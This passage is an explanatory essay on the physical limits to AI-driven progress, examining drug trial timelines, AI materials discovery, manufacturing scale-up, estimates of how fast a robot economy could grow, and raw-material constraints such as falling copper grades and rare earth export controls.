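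However, treatment takes up only about 15 months of the more than eight years, with 12 weeks in the Phase 2 trial and a year in Phase 3. The Phase 3 trial needs about 320 patients from 47 Chinese centres. If recruitment takes most of the two years left after the year of treatment, each centre enrols about one patient every three or four months. Generate Biomedicines began two asthma trials around the start of 2026 and doesn't expect to finish enrolling patients until the first half of 2028.

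There is good evidence that people could remove much of the delay. Roland reports that drug development slowed across the industry in 2025, and blames slow enrolment and longer gaps between trials. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) suggests that the slow arrival of AI drugs may have little to do with the technology, and points to uncertainty over American drug tariffs. If rentosertib's developer could recruit every participant at once and start each trial the day after the previous one ended, the programme might take two years.

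But if AI produced many more drugs worth testing, there could be too few patients to test them all. If 10,000 people with a disease are willing to join a trial, they can fill only about 30 trials the size of rentosertib's at a time. Choosing which drugs to test would then matter even more.

A more effective drug needs fewer patients. The number required to distinguish a drug's effect from chance is roughly proportional to

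(variation between patients / size of the effect)².

Doubling the effect therefore cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter. For rentosertib that would mean 80 patients instead of 320, and at the same pace of recruitment the trial would take about a year and a half instead of three years. But a small trial can easily miss a side effect. If half the patients take the drug and one person in 100 has a serious reaction, the chance of seeing no such reaction is 20 percent with 320 patients and 67 percent with 80.

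To shorten the treatment period in a trial, researchers need to measure something that changes sooner. Zasocitinib's trials could measure success after 16 weeks because psoriasis is visible on the skin. By then, 69 to 71 percent of patients taking the drug had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 to 13 percent on a placebo. For slower diseases, researchers look for a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about. Verge Genomics, an AI company, tested a drug for the nerve disease ALS and measured a protein that damaged nerves release into the blood. The protein rose when it should have fallen, and the drug did not advance beyond an early trial. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists this among the field's prominent setbacks, but surrogates are meant to reveal such failures early.

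A surrogate can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a trial that counted deaths found that the drugs were killing patients. A superintelligence would probably find promising surrogates quickly in existing patient records, but confirming them could still take years, and a surrogate may need to be confirmed again for a drug that works in a new way.

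### New materials, from a prediction to a tonne

A new battery material doesn't need a clinical trial, but somebody has to make it. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable, Mezha.Media reports. Stable here means that, according to the calculation, the atoms would not lower their energy much by rearranging into other known compounds. This helps narrow the candidates, but it doesn't show how to make a crystal or whether it would be useful. 404 Media reported doubts from other researchers, including the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, who found little evidence that the predicted compounds they examined were at once new, believable and useful.

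At the same time, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory presented A-Lab, in which robots mix powders, heat them and identify the product with X-rays. Chemistry World reports that in 17 days A-Lab appeared to make 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues reviewed the results in *Challenges in high throughput inorganic materials prediction* and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought the software had misidentified most of the products and that the rest were already known.

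The A-Lab team partly conceded. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data and re-examined the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and leaving four undecided. By their account, the robots made the intended compound a little over 60 percent of the time. That success rate is impressive for a machine working alone, but it is poor evidence that the machine can discover materials.

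At A-Lab's pace of about 3.4 attempts a day, one laboratory would take about 300 years to try making all of GNoME's stable crystals, and a thousand laboratories would take less than four months. More money and machines could therefore speed up synthesis too. Misidentified products would be a bigger problem at that scale, since people could not check them all by hand.

Once a sample works, engineers have to scale up production, which is hard because of geometry as well as cost. A reactor ten times as wide, long and high holds 1,000 times as much material but has only 100 times the surface. Each litre has a tenth as much wall through which to lose heat, so a reaction that was safe in a flask may overheat in a tank. Engineers usually deal with this by building a series of larger plants and learning from each. Going from a gram to a tonne takes six tenfold steps, or nine years if each plant takes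 18 months to build and test. Engineers who understood the process well enough to take hundredfold steps would need only four and a half years. For some materials, a company can avoid the problem by running many small reactors side by side.

Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, shows how long a new material can take to reach wide use. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated it in 2004 by peeling layers off graphite with sticky tape, and found it extremely strong and an excellent conductor. Yet in September 2026 Qian Cheng, a materials researcher at Suzhou Laboratory quoted by 季, said that many barriers to mature use remained. He said new materials often take decades to get from theoretical design to industrial production, and hoped that AI could shorten this to three to five years.

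Peeling graphene with sticky tape produces tiny flakes that are suitable for physics experiments but not for manufacturing. Manufacturers learned to grow large sheets on hot copper foil, but then had to move the one-atom-thick layer onto another surface without tearing or contaminating it. Flakes are easier than large sheets to make in bulk, but they tend to clump together and lose the properties of a single layer. Graphene also disappointed those who hoped it would replace silicon in computer chips, because ordinary graphene has no band gap, which a transistor needs to switch off properly.

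So a good part of graphene's twenty years went on unsolved problems, including what to use it for. More intelligence would help with those, so graphene is weaker evidence for a physical limit than it first appears. Building bigger factories in 2005 would have achieved little, since nobody knew what to put in them. Moderna, by contrast, already had a suitable manufacturing process in January 2020. It had made more than 100 batches of messenger RNA for human trials in the previous two years, and could make the new vaccine by much the same process. A superintelligence in a hurry would have good reason to look for designs that existing factories can make.

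## How fast factories and machines could reproduce themselves

Existing factories can make only so much, so a superintelligence that wanted to change the world on a large scale would need more of them. The third premise of the argument from physical limits is that intelligence cannot quickly increase the supply of factories, machines and other inputs. That has been true partly because nobody can manufacture workers, so a company that builds a second factory also has to find people to staff it. If robots and AI did all the work, machines could make everything needed to build more machines. Their growth would then be limited by the maximum self-reproduction rate, which is how fast an economy grows when it reinvests all its output. Estimates of this rate for present technology are roughly one doubling a year.

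### A two-sector example

A hypothetical economy has one material, steel, and one kind of machine. Each machine in the machine factory builds one new machine a year from ten tonnes of steel, and each machine in the steelworks makes 40 tonnes of steel a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year, and ore, electricity and labour are free.

If this economy has 100 machines, it grows fastest with 80 in the machine works and 20 in the steelworks. The 20 make 800 tonnes of steel a year, which is what the other 80 need to build 80 new machines. Ten of those replace worn-out machines and 70 are extra, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in about a year. Moving ten more machines from the steelworks to the machine works would slow growth, because the remaining ten could make only enough steel for 40 new machines.

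For a real economy, economists use an input-output table. As Christ explains in *A Review of Input-Output Analysis*, the table has one row and one column for each sector and shows what flowed between each pair of sectors, such as how much steel carmakers bought. A second set of tables lists the buildings and equipment that each industry uses. If the economy reinvests everything, its output has only three uses:

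x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

In this equation, x lists the output of every industry, and g is the growth rate. A lists the materials and services each industry uses up per unit of output, D lists what it needs each year to replace worn-out equipment, and B lists the stock of buildings and equipment it needs. In the example, the line for machines is 80 = 0 + 10 + 100·g, so g is 0.7. With hundreds of industries, a computer finds the mix of outputs that can grow at the highest steady rate.

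The tables assume that each product always takes the same amount of each input. A car, for example, takes the same amount of steel however expensive steel becomes, so the elasticity of substitution between inputs is zero. A low elasticity limits output when the supply of some input is fixed, as in the production function discussed earlier, but it doesn't limit output here because machines can increase the supply of every input in the tables.

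The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* traces several forecasts of explosive growth to a textbook model called AK, in which doubling capital always doubles output. The input-output calculation rests on the same assumption, which is reasonable for robots and steelworks but not for land or rich ore. The calculated growth can therefore continue only until something machines cannot reproduce runs short.

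Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That is good evidence that the inputs industries need per unit of output stay fairly stable over five years. An economy of robots would differ much more from the one in which statisticians collected the data.

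### Binder's estimate for American industry

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, applied this method to 398 American industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used government tables for 2017 and official figures on equipment, wear and plant operating hours. He assumed that robots and AI could do all the work but that technology otherwise stayed the same.

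In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000. If it replaces a worker paid $30 an hour and runs for nearly all of the 8,760 hours in a year, it does about $260,000 worth of work in that year and pays for itself in six weeks. Humanoid robots now cost a few hundred thousand dollars, so the $30,000 price depends on mass production.

| Maximum growth rate, per year | Plants run as they do today | Emergency utilisation | Plants never stop |
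|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Adding the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Adding costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Adding construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Adding consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Emergency utilisation means running plants around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, with normal pauses for maintenance and tool changes. Binder expects a robot economy to operate between that level and nonstop production. Its growth rate before subtracting consumption would therefore be between 0.59 and 0.95 a year, so it would double in somewhere between nine months and 1.2 years.

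The growth rate depends much more on how many hours plants run than on the price of robots. At emergency utilisation, paying for robots and computing lowers the growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79.

In an economy growing this fast, machinery would account for 17 percent of output instead of today's 1 percent, and construction for about 20 percent instead of 5. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4 percent, because most of the effort would go into the buildings, metals and machine tools that every industry needs.

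These growth rates are more than ten times what rich countries achieve now. The United States, for example, grows more slowly partly because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment only replaces what has worn out. Investing much more today would make little sense, since there would be nobody to work in the extra factories.

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with a coarser set of tables. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data were unreliable, the rates ranged from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France. The United States was exactly at the average of 0.54, so the result is unlikely to come from some peculiarity of American industry. The comparison is not an independent test of the method, because all the countries' tables share the same simplifications.

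### Construction lags

A construction lag is the time between committing materials to a plant and the plant's first useful output. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Builders add materials throughout construction, so the average lag is about half the construction time. For the final figures, Binder assumes an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for structures, which corresponds to roughly a year of construction.

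*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3: Going Faster* explains the effect of lags with a model of a single industry. The machines that start work today are ones that somebody began building L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−g·L). If the economy would grow at rate a without any lag, its actual rate is therefore

g = a·e^(−g·L).

The table below applies this formula to an economy with a = 0.8, close to Binder's estimate before lags, and to one whose machines are ten times as productive.

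| Average lag | Doubling time, a = 0.8 | Doubling time, a = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 8 months |

An economy with lags this long can still double every year or two, but the lags limit how much faster it can grow with better technology. With a two-year lag, making every machine ten times as productive speeds up growth less than threefold. A superintelligence that wanted very fast growth would also have to shorten construction, and some of that time is hard to cut. For example, concrete needs to harden, and chip plants need months of adjustment before most of their chips work.

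Binder thinks his first estimate was too cautious about production methods. In Part 3 he removes costs that exist only because people work in the plants, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. This change alone raises the maximum rate to 0.88 a year, assuming construction is as fast as the best demonstrated examples and regulators cause no delays. He also lets the robot economy choose some production methods from as far back as 1947, when factories used more workers and less machinery. Those methods became uneconomic as wages rose, but they would suit an economy where labour is cheap and machinery limits growth.

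Taking all these changes together, he estimates a maximum rate of one to two a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The higher figures are much less certain, because a steel mill from 1947 existed but nobody has combined it with robots, modern electronics and equipment designed to wear out quickly.

### How much people would consume

The last row of Binder's results assumes that people consume part of what the machines make. He uses a standard formula from the theory of saving:

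growth = (r − ρ)/η

Here r is the maximum growth rate, ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as they become richer. With ρ = 0.10 and η = 1.5, a maximum rate of 0.59 gives a growth rate of (0.59 − 0.10)/1.5, or about 0.33, close to the 0.32 in his table. The economy then doubles about every 2.2 years and reinvests just over half its output.

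Nobody knows whether people would save that much. If they reinvested only a fifth of what the machines could spare, growth would be about 0.2 × 0.59, or 0.12 a year, and the economy would take almost six years to double. That is much slower, but still far faster than any rich country grows now.

Competition would push saving up. If two countries start the same size with a maximum rate of 0.8, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have more than twice as much industry after two years. A government that fears its neighbour would find that gap hard to ignore, though this is a political argument that production tables can't establish.

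### The first doubling

Today's economy could not grow at the maximum rate at first, because it makes too few machines. In the two-sector example, suppose 80 of the 100 machines make steel, mostly for cars and cans, and only 20 build machines. Steel is plentiful, but the economy initially builds only 20 machines a year, and ten wear out. Even if every new machine is used to build more machines, and steel is diverted from cars and cans when needed, the number of machines takes about 2.1 years to double. By then the split between the two sectors is close to the one that allows the fastest growth, and the next doubling takes about a year.

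In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2: Transition Dynamics*, Binder first considers investors who buy goods from the ordinary economy to start a separate, fully automated one. If they spend a fraction s of national output Y on this each year, and the automated capital K reinvests everything it makes, then

dK/dt = g·K + s·Y, so K = (s·Y/g)·(e^(g·t) − 1).

Total output has doubled when the automated economy produces as much as the ordinary one. If that takes capital worth k years of output, the time needed is

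T = (1/g)·ln(1 + g·k/s).

With g = 0.6 and k = 3, investing 13 percent of output a year leads to a doubling in 4.5 years, and investing 0.1 percent leads to one in 12.5 years. Binder chose 13 percent because Americans now spend about that share of output on buildings, housing and equipment. The smaller investment is 130 times less, but the doubling takes less than three times as long, because most of the growth comes from the automated factories themselves. A small group of enthusiasts, or one permissive country, could therefore start the process without waiting for everyone else.

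The formula treats all investment as equally useful, although a builder of houses cannot immediately supply machine tools. Binder's fuller model follows 71 industries separately and calculates how quickly investment could change the mix of industries while total consumption stays at or above its present level. In the model, machinery and metals double within months, because so little of today's economy makes them. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly, because they are already large and each power station takes a lot of capital. Binder uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size, because producing anything takes energy.

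With no lags and everything above today's consumption reinvested, energy output doubles in 2.4 years at emergency utilisation. More realistic saving and construction times make it slower:

| Maximum share of output invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30 percent | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range. With half of output invested and a half-year lag, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. Investing more than about 70 percent of output makes no difference, because the industries that make capital goods can't use the extra money any faster. Scrapping unwanted shops and offices for their materials saves a few months at most, because people still use most of what exists and houses can't be converted into machine tools.

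In the model, about 20 million robots are at work around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder compares this with an Epoch AI study, which found that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand suddenly soared. The two estimates agree fairly well for the early years, so robots themselves are unlikely to be the main constraint.

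All these times are measured from when machines can do the work, and the model assumes that investors respond immediately and already know how to run automated building sites. Hesitation and early mistakes would add time, but companies would probably have built many robots and power stations before automation was complete, which would save time. Binder did not try to estimate the net effect.

### Directing people before replacing them

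Davidson and Hadshar think that AI would increase physical production even before there were many robots. In their first stage, workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI watches them work, advises each of them and reorganises the factory around them. They estimate that individual workers could become about twice as productive, that better management could raise output about threefold, and that the number of manual workers could double as office workers switched to physical work. Together, these changes would multiply today's output by twelve, which they round down to about ten.

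That figure is probably too high. The three factors may overlap, since well-run firms attract good workers and train them well. In Part 3, Binder cites American data in which a factory more productive than 90 percent of its competitors makes about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average one. He assumes that AI could remove only about a third of the differences between factories, because the rest come from things such as location and pricing.

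Extra workers also need materials and equipment. Binder's figures imply that running every American plant all week would roughly double output, so most of a tenfold increase would require new machines or much better ways of using the old ones. Still, a smaller gain could come quickly, because it requires only better software and people willing to follow its instructions.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they needed roughly two years to produce value equal to that capital. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. But the method based on manufacturers' capital omits the mines, power stations and transport that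 supply them. Binder's figure is more reliable because his tables include all of these, though the results are similar.

Their other method starts with a robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. If the robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive, it does $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots, and building them quickly, would raise the cost, so they lengthen the estimate to one or two years. Free AI engineering might then halve it.

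These adjustments are rough, and Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method than on the first. They conclude that the doubling time is likely to be a few years, not months or decades, which is a looser estimate than either calculation gives. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, while the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

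Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience. Across many industries, costs halve after production has doubled between one and five times. Suppose costs halve after every three doublings, and each halving doubles the growth rate. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the three after that three months each. If this pattern continued indefinitely, all the doublings would finish within six years.

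Construction lags make this much slower. Under Binder's formula with a six-month lag, halving the cost of machines raises the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.98 a year instead of doubling it, and each further halving helps less. For each halving to double the growth rate, construction times would have to fall along with costs. Davidson and Hadshar suggest this might eventually happen with much smaller machines, in a third stage based on nanotechnology.

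### Specialised parts and missing skills

Input-output tables average over very different products. Binder's equipment data cover only about 70 broad industries, so he had to use one figure for all machinery makers. Such averages hide products that only a few companies can make, such as a special bearing or transformer. Binder also counts the time it takes to build equipment such as turbines, but not the years that customers spend in the queue for it.

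This matters less if the economy is already growing steadily. Suppose a specialised part takes three years to make and accounts for 1 percent of all capital. If the economy grows at 0.59 a year, it becomes about six times as large in three years, so makers must keep about six times as much capital tied up in these parts as they would without the delay. That raises total capital needs by around 5 percent and barely slows growth. But when growth is just starting, if nobody ordered extra parts in advance, no extra parts will be ready for the first three years, and a factory that needs one may sit unfinished. The averaging is therefore a stronger objection to Binder's date for the first doubling than to his estimate of the maximum rate.

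The assumption of full automation is more open to doubt. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Economy Is a Graph Not a Pipeline*, one reader recalls that Tesla struggled to get robots to handle sheets of flexible material, so people still had to do it. Another says that wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable inside a car, also require people. Engineers can sometimes avoid such a task by changing the product, for example by replacing loose wires with rigid conductors that a robot can bolt together. A superintelligence would probably be good at such redesigns, but it would still have to test each one and retool the factory.

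Binder argues that hardware has not been the main obstacle. Operators began using remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. These examples show that competently controlled machines can do skilled physical work. They are much weaker evidence about speed or cost, because people mostly used such machines where people could not go, and were willing to pay a lot for them.

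He also thinks that a few tasks that only people can do would not matter much at first. If people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. If output doubled every 1.2 years, that would take about five years. This works if those workers can learn the remaining task. If the task takes years of training, as repairing high-voltage equipment does, growth would stall long before output rose 20-fold, unless AI could guide beginners through the work. In that case, Davidson and Hadshar's first stage would help the second.

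### Possible growth and likely growth

Vasco Grilo shared Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum. Grilo commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because the calculations give the fastest growth that certain production methods allow. The probability of reaching that rate depends on when full automation arrives, what owners do with their profits and what governments permit.

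But the third premise is about what is possible, and Binder's results are good evidence against it for manufacturing, provided that robots can do the work. He is right that a shortage of factories would not by itself keep growth at a few percent a year. He goes a little too far, though, in saying that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen, since someone could expect full automation and also expect voters to restrict it.

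A reader of Binder's first article raised a different objection, that companies produce things because somebody eventually wants them, so an economy that doubled every month would need people who wanted a new car every other day. Another reader answered by imagining a planet where automated factories build more factories regardless of what the animals there want. The first reader replied that this might be possible but was hardly a normal extension of today's economy, in which people are still in charge.

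If output doubled every year, a lack of demand would not slow growth for several years. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Even at the fastest of his central growth rates, before subtracting consumption, output would take about two and a half years to grow tenfold once the economy had the right mix of industries. It would take almost five years if half of output went to consumers. During that time, other factory owners would buy much of the output, in the form of buildings, machines and materials for new factories.

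Whether people could afford the products is less clear. If robots replaced most workers and a few companies owned the robots, many people might want ten times as much but be unable to pay for it. Owners could still build for themselves, for governments or for armies, so production might grow while most people gained little. But if owners wanted to sell only to households, low wages would make new factories less profitable, and growth would fall well below the rate the machines made possible.

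## Raw materials

Binder's growth calculation becomes less reliable as miners use up the best deposits, because machines can build more mines but cannot make more ore. He thinks the problem is manageable, and argues in his interview with Forethought that raw-material scarcity "isn't a hard barrier". Fukuyama expects that growth of 10 percent a year would soon exhaust nearly everything. Copper is a good test of these views because almost every electrical machine needs it and it is much scarcer than iron or aluminium.

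### Reserves and resources

Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably today. Resources include reserves, known deposits that are too poor or too remote to be worth mining yet, and often an estimate of undiscovered deposits. The United States Geological Survey's annual *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* calls reserves a "working inventory" because companies explore only as far ahead as their business requires.

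A metal's reserves rise with its price. A tonne of rock with 0.5 percent copper holds five kilograms of the metal, worth about $49 at the average price in 2025. If a company spends $30 to mine and process each tonne, it can profit from any rock with more than about 0.31 percent copper. If the price doubles, that threshold falls to about 0.15 percent, and reserves grow even if no one discovers new deposits.

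In 1970 geologists put world copper reserves at 280 million tonnes. Miners have since produced 712 million tonnes, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million. Estimates of total resources rose too, from 1.6 billion tonnes to about 5 billion. Flanagan's *Copper* (2026), a USGS data sheet, puts 1.5 billion of that in known deposits and 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones. At 2025's output of 23 million tonnes, the reserves would last about 43 years, roughly as long as the 1970 reserves would have lasted at 1970's output. That number of years mostly reflects how far ahead mining companies plan.

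### How fast mines can deliver

People have mined roughly 800 million tonnes of copper so far, and most of it is still in use in buildings, cables and machines. Mining now adds about 3 percent to that each year. If an economy needs copper in proportion to its size, growing by 10 percent in a year takes 80 million tonnes. Doubling in a year takes 800 million, about 35 times what mines produce now. Today's reserves contain enough copper for the first doubling without any new discoveries, but it would be hard to mine it in time.

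Copper mines are already struggling to keep up with smelters. A smelter normally charges mines a fee for processing their ore, but the International Energy Agency reports that the benchmark fee for 2026 fell to zero. Smelters, mostly in China, had expanded faster than the supply of ore. The agency also projects that copper supply from existing and planned mines will fall 25 percent short of demand in 2035. In practice, prices would rise until some buyers switched materials or went without.

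A new mine has typically taken more than a decade to go from discovery to first production. Construction usually takes only two to four years, and the rest is spent on drilling, engineering studies, financing and permits. A superintelligence could probably greatly shorten the search and the studies. But a large open pit also needs a mill, water, power and a dam to hold waste, and miners may have to remove hundreds of millions of tonnes of rock before they reach the ore.

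Lithium shows how fast mining has grown when demand was strong. According to the USGS, mines outside the United States produced 6,100 tonnes in 1994, and world output reached 290,000 tonnes in 2025, so output doubled about every five and a half years. That is far slower than the yearly doubling in Binder's model, but investors' caution kept growth below the physical maximum. Lithium companies cut investment by around 40 percent in 2025 after two years of low prices, and by early 2026 the price had more than doubled.

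### Falling grades and Skinner's barrier

Miners generally take the richest ore first. The average grade of mined copper ore, meaning the share of it that is copper, has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent. A tonne of copper now takes about 200 tonnes of ore instead of 50, and the cost of digging and crushing is roughly proportional to the amount of ore:

mining cost per tonne of metal ∝ 1/grade.

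Smelting costs don't rise in the same way, because mills first turn the ore into a concentrate with about 30 percent copper, whatever the ore's grade. The total cost therefore rises more slowly than the formula suggests. Fizaine and Court, whom Binder cites, compared 34 metals and found that halving the grade raises total energy use by about half. Better technology has so far more than offset this for copper, which cost less in 2025 than in 1900, after inflation.

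The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that for scarce metals this gradual rise in the energy needed per tonne would end in a sudden jump. In a rich deposit, copper forms minerals of its own, and a mill can crush the rock and float the copper grains off. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms take the place of other atoms inside silicate crystals, and getting them out requires breaking down the whole crystal chemically. Skinner thought very little copper lay between these extremes. For copper the jump would come at a grade of about 0.1 percent, below which the energy needed per tonne would rise by an estimated 100 to 1,000 times. This remains a hypothesis, partly because companies have had little reason to sample rock that poor.

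### Copper for a larger economy

Binder estimated how far copper grades would fall if copper use grew along with the economy. He used surveys of copper deposits to find the grade of the poorest ore miners would need, and assumed that mining equipment per tonne of copper rises as the formula above implies.

| Size of economy | Extra copper needed | Grade of poorest ore mined | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
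|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | – | about 0.5% (average) | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.8 billion tonnes | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.35 times |
| 5 times | 3.2 billion tonnes | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2 times |
| 10 times | 7.2 billion tonnes | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 times |

An economy five times as large would have to get more than half of its extra copper from undiscovered deposits. An economy ten times as large would need more than the entire 5 billion tonnes. Its poorest ore would also fall below 0.2 percent copper, roughly the practical limit for present mills, and come close to Skinner's barrier. Binder accepts that his smooth cost estimate probably breaks down there. If engineers kept designing things as they do now, copper would become a serious problem after the economy had doubled about three times.

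They would have good reason to switch to aluminium. It conducts 61 percent as well as copper, so an aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use it. Binder says that motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger and heavier. The wire is lighter, but a thicker winding needs a larger iron core. One of his readers doubted that they would be heavier, but the increase is modest either way. Flanagan lists other substitutes, including optical fibre for telephone cables, plastic for water pipes, and steel or titanium for heat exchangers.

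Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. Replacing all 7.2 billion tonnes of the extra copper would take about 3.6 billion tonnes of aluminium, and smelting it would use about 54,000 terawatt-hours. That is 21 months of the world's present electricity supply, or about two months' supply for an economy with ten times as much electricity. Copper would still be better for some compact motors and connectors, and there would be plenty for those if cables and pipes no longer used it.

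Binder estimates that poorer ores across all metals would reduce the maximum growth rate only from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year, lengthening the doubling time by about eight days. The effect is small because mining accounts for only about 4 percent of the supply chain for new buildings and equipment. He thinks even this estimate of the slowdown is too high, because it assumes that nobody switches to cheaper materials.

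However, his method treats every shortage as a higher cost, and some shortages stop production. According to the IEA, a tripling of rare earth prices would make a car only 0.1 percent more expensive. Yet when China restricted exports of some rare earths in April 2025, several carmakers had to slow or stop their production lines because they could not get rare earth magnets. A material that accounts for a tiny share of costs can still stop production, at least until engineers design around it.

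### Abundant elements, by-products and scarce elements

Aluminium makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust, so electricity limits its production much more than geology does. Iron is nearly as common. Roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel are now in use, and ten times as much would take another 270 billion tonnes of iron, about three times today's reserves and roughly equal to the resources geologists have identified. But iron ores differ in grade by only about a factor of two, so mining costs would rise at most 1.4 times, and Skinner expected no barrier for elements this common.

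The supply of by-products is harder to expand. Almost all cobalt comes from copper or nickel mines, which won't dig twice as much rock just because cobalt has become more expensive. Battery makers can avoid the problem by using iron phosphate, which contains no cobalt. Magnets that have to work at high temperatures need dysprosium, which occurs mixed with much larger amounts of other rare earths. Binder expects a robot economy to mine 50 to 100 times as much material as the dysprosium it needs, and to store or throw away the rest. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths, but they hold only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

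Some elements are scarce enough to rule out particular designs. Binder worked out what materials would be needed for a very light solar power system based on perovskites, crystals that in this case contain caesium and iodine.

| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts, million tonnes | Needed for 1,000 terawatts, million tonnes | Reserves, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 |
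| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 87,000 |

Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater if necessary. The oceans contain far more than enough, but at a concentration of only about 0.06 grams per tonne. Getting 9.1 million tonnes would require all the iodine in 150,000 cubic kilometres of water, about four times what the world's rivers carry to the sea in a year. Using a different solar cell would be much better. Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible, and ordinary silicon panels need neither caesium nor iodine.

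Another reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire world economy. Gold alone could plausibly cost that much. Ordinary rock contains about four grams of gold per thousand tonnes, so producing the roughly 3,300 tonnes now mined each year would take more than 800 billion tonnes of rock. At $150 a tonne, dissolving it would cost more than $120 trillion. But electronics use only about 300 tonnes of gold a year, and people already own more than 200,000 tonnes, mostly as jewellery and bars. If the owners were willing to sell, that gold could supply ten times what electronics use today for about 70 years. Silver is a bigger concern because industry uses more than half of the supply, though copper can replace it in many electrical contacts.

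### Would fast growth exhaust nearly everything?

For copper, Fukuyama's claim is easy to check. If copper in use grows in proportion to the economy, and nobody switches to other materials, a stock of S million tonnes lasts

T = ln(1 + S/800)/g years,

where g is the continuous growth rate and 800 is the amount already mined, in millions of tonnes.

| Growth of the economy | Reserves last | Known deposits last | All estimated resources last |
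|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent a year | 32 years | 43 years | 80 years |
| 10 percent a year | 8 years | 11 years | 21 years |
| Doubling every year | 1.2 years | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| Size of economy when they run out | 2.2 times today's | 2.9 times | 7.3 times |

At 10 percent growth, the known copper would be gone in 11 years, so Fukuyama is right that it would run out soon. But the economy would be more than seven times its present size by the time all the estimated resources were gone, so this limit hardly supports his doubts about explosive growth. Larger resources would not add much time. If geologists had underestimated them threefold, copper would last ten more years at 10 percent growth and less than a year and a half more with yearly doublings.

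Many raw materials would not run out as the economy grew. Iron, aluminium, silicon and magnesium are common in ordinary rock and can replace scarcer metals in most uses, though less conveniently. Farmland and fresh water need not run short either, because an economy made up mostly of machines could grow tenfold without needing more food.

### Refining and export controls

Recent problems with raw materials have come more from who refines them than from how much is in the ground. According to Flanagan, China mines 8 percent of the world's copper but refines 48 percent. The IEA found that China was the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of 70 percent. Many minor metals are by-products of copper, zinc and lead smelting, so a country that loses its smelters also loses its domestic supply of those metals.

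China still requires export licences for the seven rare earths it restricted in April 2025. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls, including on some products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, but suspended them after talks with the United States. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. China has also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on sales to American military users remains in force.

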